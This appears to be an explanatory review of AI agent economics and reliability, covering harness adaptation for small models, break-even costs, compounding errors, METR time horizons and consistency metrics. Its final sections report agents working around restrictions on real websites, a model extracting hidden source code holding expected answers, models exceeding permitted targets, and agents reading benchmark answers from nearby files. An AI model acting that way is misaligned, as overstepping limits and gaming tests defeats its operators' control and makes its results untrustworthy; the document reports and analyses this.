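*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) tested how far a better harness can make up for a smaller model. It compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with three small open-weight models on seven kinds of routine work. For each combination of task and small model, an optimizer running on Gemini 3.1 Pro read the records of failed attempts, changed the harness and kept the changes that improved results. The researchers then tested the finished harness on new examples.

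Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters, did best of the three. Costs in the table are averages per attempt.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma, general harness | Gemma, adapted harness | Cost, Gemini | Cost, Gemma adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing attendance | 96.5% | 91.7% | 95.7% | $0.894 | $0.027 |
| Approving budgets | 97.3% | 75.0% | 98.3% | $0.219 | $0.017 |
| Stock alerts | 86.7% | 5.0% | 58.9% | $5.785 | $0.089 |
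| Detecting sensor anomalies | 98.9% | 5.0% | 99.4% | $1.450 | $0.033 |
| Writing website tests | 85.7% | 9.9% | 98.1% | $0.667 | $0.021 |
| Managing a shop's website | 76.7% | 1.1% | 45.6% | $2.011 | $0.165 |
| Restructuring code | 86.1% | 32.2% | 65.0% | $1.116 | $0.147 |
| Average | 89.7% | 31.4% | 80.2% | $1.735 | $0.071 |

The successful harnesses mostly repaired failures in which the model didn't follow its instructions or lacked some knowledge about the task. Each of these appeared in 81% of the harnesses. Wrong or malformed tool calls appeared in 62%, and losing track of a long history in 33%. The usual repair was to add information to the prompt.

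For budget approval, the new harness gave Gemma a fixed plan and fewer tools, and blocked duplicate messages to the same person. For anomaly detection, it cut the number of tools from more than 40 to seven, added a simpler one for database queries and explained how the database's tables are named. These changes raised Gemma's success from 5% to 99%, which suggests it could already do the analysis.

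Yang and colleagues claim in their title that their agents are 90% cheaper. They calculated costs by multiplying the tokens in each run by the providers' list prices. For Gemma, the saving was 96% on average and ranged from 87% to 98%. Gemma was even cheaper with the general harness, at $0.043, but it failed most of the time, so the saving came from the small model and the accuracy from the new harness. Dividing the average cost by the success rate gives about $1.93 per completed task for Gemini and $0.09 for Gemma. The comparison somewhat favours Gemma, because nobody tried to make Gemini's harness cheaper.

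The method significantly improved 16 of the 21 combinations, but only seven caught up with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ministral 3, with 8 billion parameters, still averaged just 25% and solved none of the stock or anomaly tasks. Adaptation worked best where every example followed the same procedure. Mixing more procedures into two of the tasks lowered success from 89.1% to 68.0%. Each model also needed its own harness, so a team that switches models has to repeat the search.

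### When a one-time cost pays off

Adapting a harness or fine-tuning a model costs money once and saves some on every later task. If the one-time cost is C and the saving per task is s, the investment pays for itself after

N = C/s

tasks. Yang and colleagues allowed $20 for each search and calculate that this is recovered after 13 runs on average. However, they searched three times for each combination and kept the best harness, so the real cost was up to $60 and the average is closer to 39 runs. With Gemma, $60 takes about 300 budget approvals to recover, because Gemini was already cheap on that task. These figures leave out the work of preparing examples with known answers for the search.

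Failures also reduce the saving. Gemma costs $1.66 less per attempt than Gemini but fails 9.5 more times in 100. If fixing a failure costs F dollars, the saving per task is 1.66 − 0.095F, which reaches zero when F is about $17.50. At $120 an hour, that is less than nine minutes of someone's time. This doesn't matter on tasks where Gemma matches Gemini, but on the shop website, fixing failures could easily make Gemma more expensive overall.

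The same rule applies to fine-tuning, though the one-time cost is usually higher. The main reinforcement learning run by Raoof and colleagues took about 1,100 processor-hours, or about $3,300 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. If the trained model saved $1.66 per task, it would pay for itself after about 2,000 tasks. If it replaced an already cheap model and saved only 5 cents per task, it would take about 66,000 tasks. Earlier training, failed runs and salaries would raise these numbers, and an agent pretrained on interaction data, like Gato, would need far more computation up front.

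Falling prices also raise the break-even point. If Gemini's price halved and Gemma's stayed the same, the saving per task would drop to $0.80 and the break-even point would rise from 2,000 tasks to about 4,200. A team should therefore train only if it expects to recover its costs within months, before a cheaper model removes the reason for training. A harness search costs much less, so it makes sense to try that first.

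### Do longer runs cancel falling prices?

In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that agents were handling longer tasks partly by spending much more on each hour of work. Ord used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete half the time. Ord divided the cost of reaching a given length by that length. For GPT-5, this gave about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, which is close to Ord's figure for a human software engineer.

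Ord calls this moderate evidence and warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were rough estimates. The method probably also overstates costs, because METR's chart shows the largest budget allowed for any task. A few long tasks can need a large budget, while typical ones use little of it.

Token prices have since fallen quickly. An index of average token prices from the data company Silicon Data dropped 54% between late May and October 2026, to less than $1 per million tokens (Phillips, 2026, *The AI boom has a new complication*). GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens when Sasso and colleagues used it in their grid. A second index, based on what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, fell 48% from its February peak. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, attributes the decline to price cuts and to customers choosing cheaper models.

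Longer runs can lower the average price of an input token because a larger share of their input comes from the cache. Under the assumptions in the caching table, going from 20 steps to 200 lowers that average by 38% but makes the whole run cost 47 times as much. An index of token prices therefore doesn't show how the cost of a task has changed.

Total spending is more informative. Phillips reports that businesses using Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, used more tokens in August and September 2026, but their spending on tokens stayed flat, so growing use almost exactly offset the fall in prices. These totals don't distinguish longer runs from more tasks, so the cost of a typical task may have risen or fallen.

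Companies have also started to limit spending directly. Uber capped AI spending at $1,500 per employee per month, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). When token prices fall, the number of steps a fixed budget buys grows more slowly than the number of tokens, because the cost of a long run that keeps its full history grows roughly with the square of its length. If every token became 54% cheaper, the same money would pay for more than twice as many tokens but only about 47% more steps.

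## Do more capable models become more reliable?

If better models become reliable on their own, a team may save money by waiting for the next one instead of adapting a harness or training a model now. One argument for waiting is that an improvement of less than one percentage point per step can turn an agent that usually fails at a long task into one that usually succeeds. Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right and a single wrong step ruins the task. It completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. At 99.9% per step, the probability is 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

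Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how long a task can be before an agent's success rate drops to a chosen level s. If every step has the same accuracy p, errors are independent and the agent never corrects one, then pᴴ = s, and the length is

H = ln(s)/ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Success on 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
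|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Each time the error rate per step falls to a tenth of its previous value, an agent can handle tasks about ten times as long. Progress can therefore look slow on single-step tests while the length of task an agent can complete grows exponentially.

### Keeping a running total

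Sinha and colleagues tested this on a task that required no planning or outside knowledge, so its length was almost the only difficulty. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

The team first tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, which had to answer without reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted considerably longer before making a mistake, even though the task required no extra knowledge, which supports the case for waiting.

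Reasoning made a much larger difference. The team gave leading 2025 models many words at once and searched for the most words they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column gives the error rate that the formula implies.

| Model | Words in one turn | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
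| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

A test of single additions would barely distinguish these models, because their implied accuracies are all between 99.8% and 99.99%. But GPT-5 could add 18 times as many numbers as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get past six words.

Adding numbers is very different from real work such as repairing software, where an agent chooses among many possible actions and several plans may work. Sinha and colleagues therefore describe progress on their addition task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

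### When one error leads to another

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but the same experiments show that they aren't. If they were, a model that erred on 1% of turns would keep a correct total for 69 turns about half the time. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect at first but didn't keep a correct total for 15 turns, because its accuracy fell as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues gave models artificial histories in which a chosen share of the totals were wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later turns incorrect. With an error-free history, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse they did at that turn, so greater size did not solve the problem. Gumaan's very small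 models repeated failed calls for a similar reason.

Using a larger model did not by itself stop earlier mistakes from leading to more mistakes, but reasoning before answering did. At turn 100, Qwen3 models that reasoned first were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. Reinforcement learning may have made them less inclined to continue a pattern. The harness also removed their earlier reasoning, which left less text to influence them. For models that didn't reason, deleting the earlier turns helped, while an instruction to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

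An agent that repairs its errors can succeed more often even if it makes just as many. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors before they do any damage. Only 0.1% of steps then cause a failure, and success on 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, as if the agent made one-tenth as many errors. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes the increase in the length of tasks agents can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. But an agent can repair only the errors it notices while it can still undo them.

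### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR measures agents' progress on more realistic work. It pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human completion time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human completion time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can run.

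METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. The 2025 figures below appear in a forum post by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. The Claude Opus 4.6 figures are METR's first estimates, from February 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 14 |

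If the number of steps grew in proportion to human time and every step had the same chance of error, the ratio of the 50% time horizon to the 80% time horizon would always be ln(0.5)/ln(0.8) ≈ 3.1. The measured ratios are larger because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A slightly lower error rate would help most on the tasks with mixed results. The tasks that GPT-5 never solved probably require something it lacked.

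Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew more than sixfold and the 80% horizon only about 2.5-fold. That suggests dependable performance is improving more slowly than occasional success, but the numbers are uncertain because METR enlarged its task set between the two measurements and corrected a calculation error in March. After the correction, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers the 50% and 80% trends very similar and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow them.

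Neither number is much help to a business that wants 99% success. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short. Extending GPT-5's curve through its two published points, on a logarithmic time scale, gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. No measurements support extending the curve that far, but the result shows that a two-hour horizon is a poor guide to which tasks the model can do dependably.

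The original test no longer measures newer models reliably. *How to game the METR plot* points out that it contained only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

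Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially in that update, but that models were weaker at work requiring judgement. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new tests of AI systems useful. Models had still improved at such work. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the improvement in programming, is harder to apply when no program can check the result. Waiting for better models may therefore take longer to help with work that requires judgement.

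### From benchmarks to paid work

The best evidence for waiting for better models is the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators find the result at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) reported that the best agent scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, a sixteenfold rise in 13 months. Over that period, waiting for a better model would have been a better choice than perfecting a harness for the 2025 agents.

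Developers train leading models on agent tasks, so part of what a customer gets from a new model is fine-tuning that the developer has paid for. An average of 41.3% doesn't show whether an agent that produces a good result today would do so again tomorrow.

Results from ordinary office work are less encouraging. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Because company work differs in many ways from self-contained test tasks, this gap doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks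 wrongly, but it does show that a long horizon on such tasks can't simply be carried over to a company's own work.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

Most of these measurements concern how often agents succeed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents also became more dependable as models became more capable. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA, many of which involve searching the web, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

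Rabanser and colleagues borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results, measured by the Brier score.
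- Safety, in a narrow sense, is how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the consequences are.

The overall reliability score averages the first three. Safety stays separate because an average would hide the disasters caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p). This is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Outcome consistency is 1 minus the variance as a share of that maximum:

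1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)².

Four successes in five runs of a task give a success rate of p = 0.8 and a consistency of 0.36. Three successes give a consistency of 0.04. Five successes and five failures both give 1, because the measure covers only repeatability. The agent's score is its average consistency over all tasks.

The published scores make agents look somewhat more consistent than they are because the formula is applied to only five runs per task. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but by luck it will sometimes succeed or fail in at least four of the five runs, so its average score is 0.2. An agent with an 80% chance on every task should score 0.36 but averages about 0.49.

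### Better calibrated, still inconsistent

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists scores for all 15 agents. Averaging the five least accurate and the five most accurate gives this comparison:

| | Five least accurate | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Calibration (1 minus calibration error) | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Tasks without a rule violation | 85% | 97% |
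| Outcome consistency | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 85% | 89% |

The more accurate agents had about two thirds fewer failures and about two thirds less calibration error. They also broke rules on far fewer tasks, although incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Consistency improved much less, with the distance from a perfect score shrinking by only about a third, from 0.29 to 0.19. Nearly all agents handled failing tools well, but some still did worse when a request was reworded.

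Discrimination generally improved in recent models on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate of the 15 agents, at 80%, had an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance, so an operator could learn little from its confidence about which results to check. Kaddour and colleagues found the same problem in coding agents.

Part of the improvement in calibration may come from higher accuracy rather than better confidence estimates. An agent that states 85% confidence on every task has a calibration error of 0.52 if it succeeds 33% of the time, but only 0.08 if it succeeds 77% of the time. This would explain how calibration could improve so much while discrimination improved so little.

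Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task and uses different ones on different runs. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

These results rest on only two benchmarks, with one harness for each. Bjarnason and colleagues found that changing the harness alone could move a model's score by almost 29 points, so measured reliability might also change with another harness. The τ-bench set has only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because researchers had found errors in the other 24, so each task is worth almost four points. A language model judged the rule violations. Where the models allowed it, the team set the temperature to zero, which may have made agents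 look steadier than they would be in ordinary use.

The preprint's formula for consistency was also wrong. It divided an estimate of the variance by p(1 − p), which with five runs always gave 1.25 unless all five agreed. This produced a score of −0.25, which was then set to 0, so a task with four successes scored the same as one with two. Outside readers noticed the error, and the final version uses (2p − 1)². The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file in a neighbouring folder or from copies on the web, and blocked both. The main conclusion held after both corrections, but comparisons with the preprint's consistency scores are useless.

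### Does enough accuracy make reliability redundant?

An agent capable enough to always succeed is perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully claim 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability would need no separate attention in such an agent, but they consider this of little practical use because agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep making the tasks harder. While agents still fail, an operator can plan around one that always fails on the same tasks, but has to check everything from an equally accurate one that fails unpredictably.

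The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, at least for consistency. An agent with average accuracy a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², with the minimum occurring when it is equally likely to succeed on every task. At 80% accuracy the minimum is 0.36, so equally accurate agents can differ widely in consistency. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%, so much of this possible difference disappears well before an agent is perfect.

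The last few failures can still do harm. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that agents working alone where mistakes could do serious harm need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being an issue, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. They also list reasons they might be wrong, one being that agents would reach a perfect score in about three years if the trend in the paper's reliability scores continued in a straight line. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

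The arithmetic of long tasks supports the expectation that more capable models become more reliable. If errors are independent, an agent whose horizon (the length of task it can complete) grows tenfold fails about a tenth as often on a task it already does well. METR's 2025 paper found that horizons doubled about every seven months, so a tenfold increase takes about 23 months. Going from 99% to 99.999% reliability requires three such increases, which would take almost six years. Newsroom America reports a faster rate of one doubling every four months, which would shorten this to a little over three years. Both estimates assume that the trend continues and that better models can fix the remaining failures. A vague request or a false entry in a database could keep causing errors at the same rate even as models improve.

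Running several agents and comparing their answers won't necessarily bring reliability sooner. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together, so their error rates can't simply be multiplied. Two agents that each miss 1% of errors would together miss only 1 in 10,000 if their misses were independent, but more if they tend to miss the same errors.

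### Working around restrictions

An agent can also fail by completing a task in a way that involves something its operator had ruled out, and the arithmetic of small gains doesn't cover that case. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude agents had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, the agent had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal.

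The ability to work around obstacles is usually useful. An agent whose search tool has stopped working, for example, should try another. To treat a missing permission differently from a broken tool, the agent has to recognise that somebody set the limit on purpose and give that more weight than finishing the task. Suppose an agent can get around 10% of the restrictions it meets and does so in half of those cases, so it breaks 5% of them. If a more skilful successor can get around 60% and is just as willing to do so, it breaks 30%.

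Training can make this worse if it rewards finishing the task regardless of how the agent does it. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted such attempts, which could be treated as signs of greater ability or as rule-breaking.

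Newer models can also be much better at staying within limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when tested without its usual safeguards, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra did so in none. But OpenAI built this test in response to an earlier incident and credits research on alignment as well as capability, so the improvement isn't evidence that greater capability alone keeps models within limits. GPT-6 Astra may also still exceed its permissions in rare cases that the test didn't catch.

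The lower rate of rule violations in the Princeton study is encouraging but limited evidence, because following the rules in τ-bench usually helps the agent succeed. An agent that breaks the airline's policy often leaves the database in the wrong state and fails the task, whereas the restrictions in Anthropic's report were obstacles to the agent's goal. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a measure that doesn't depend on the model stopping itself.
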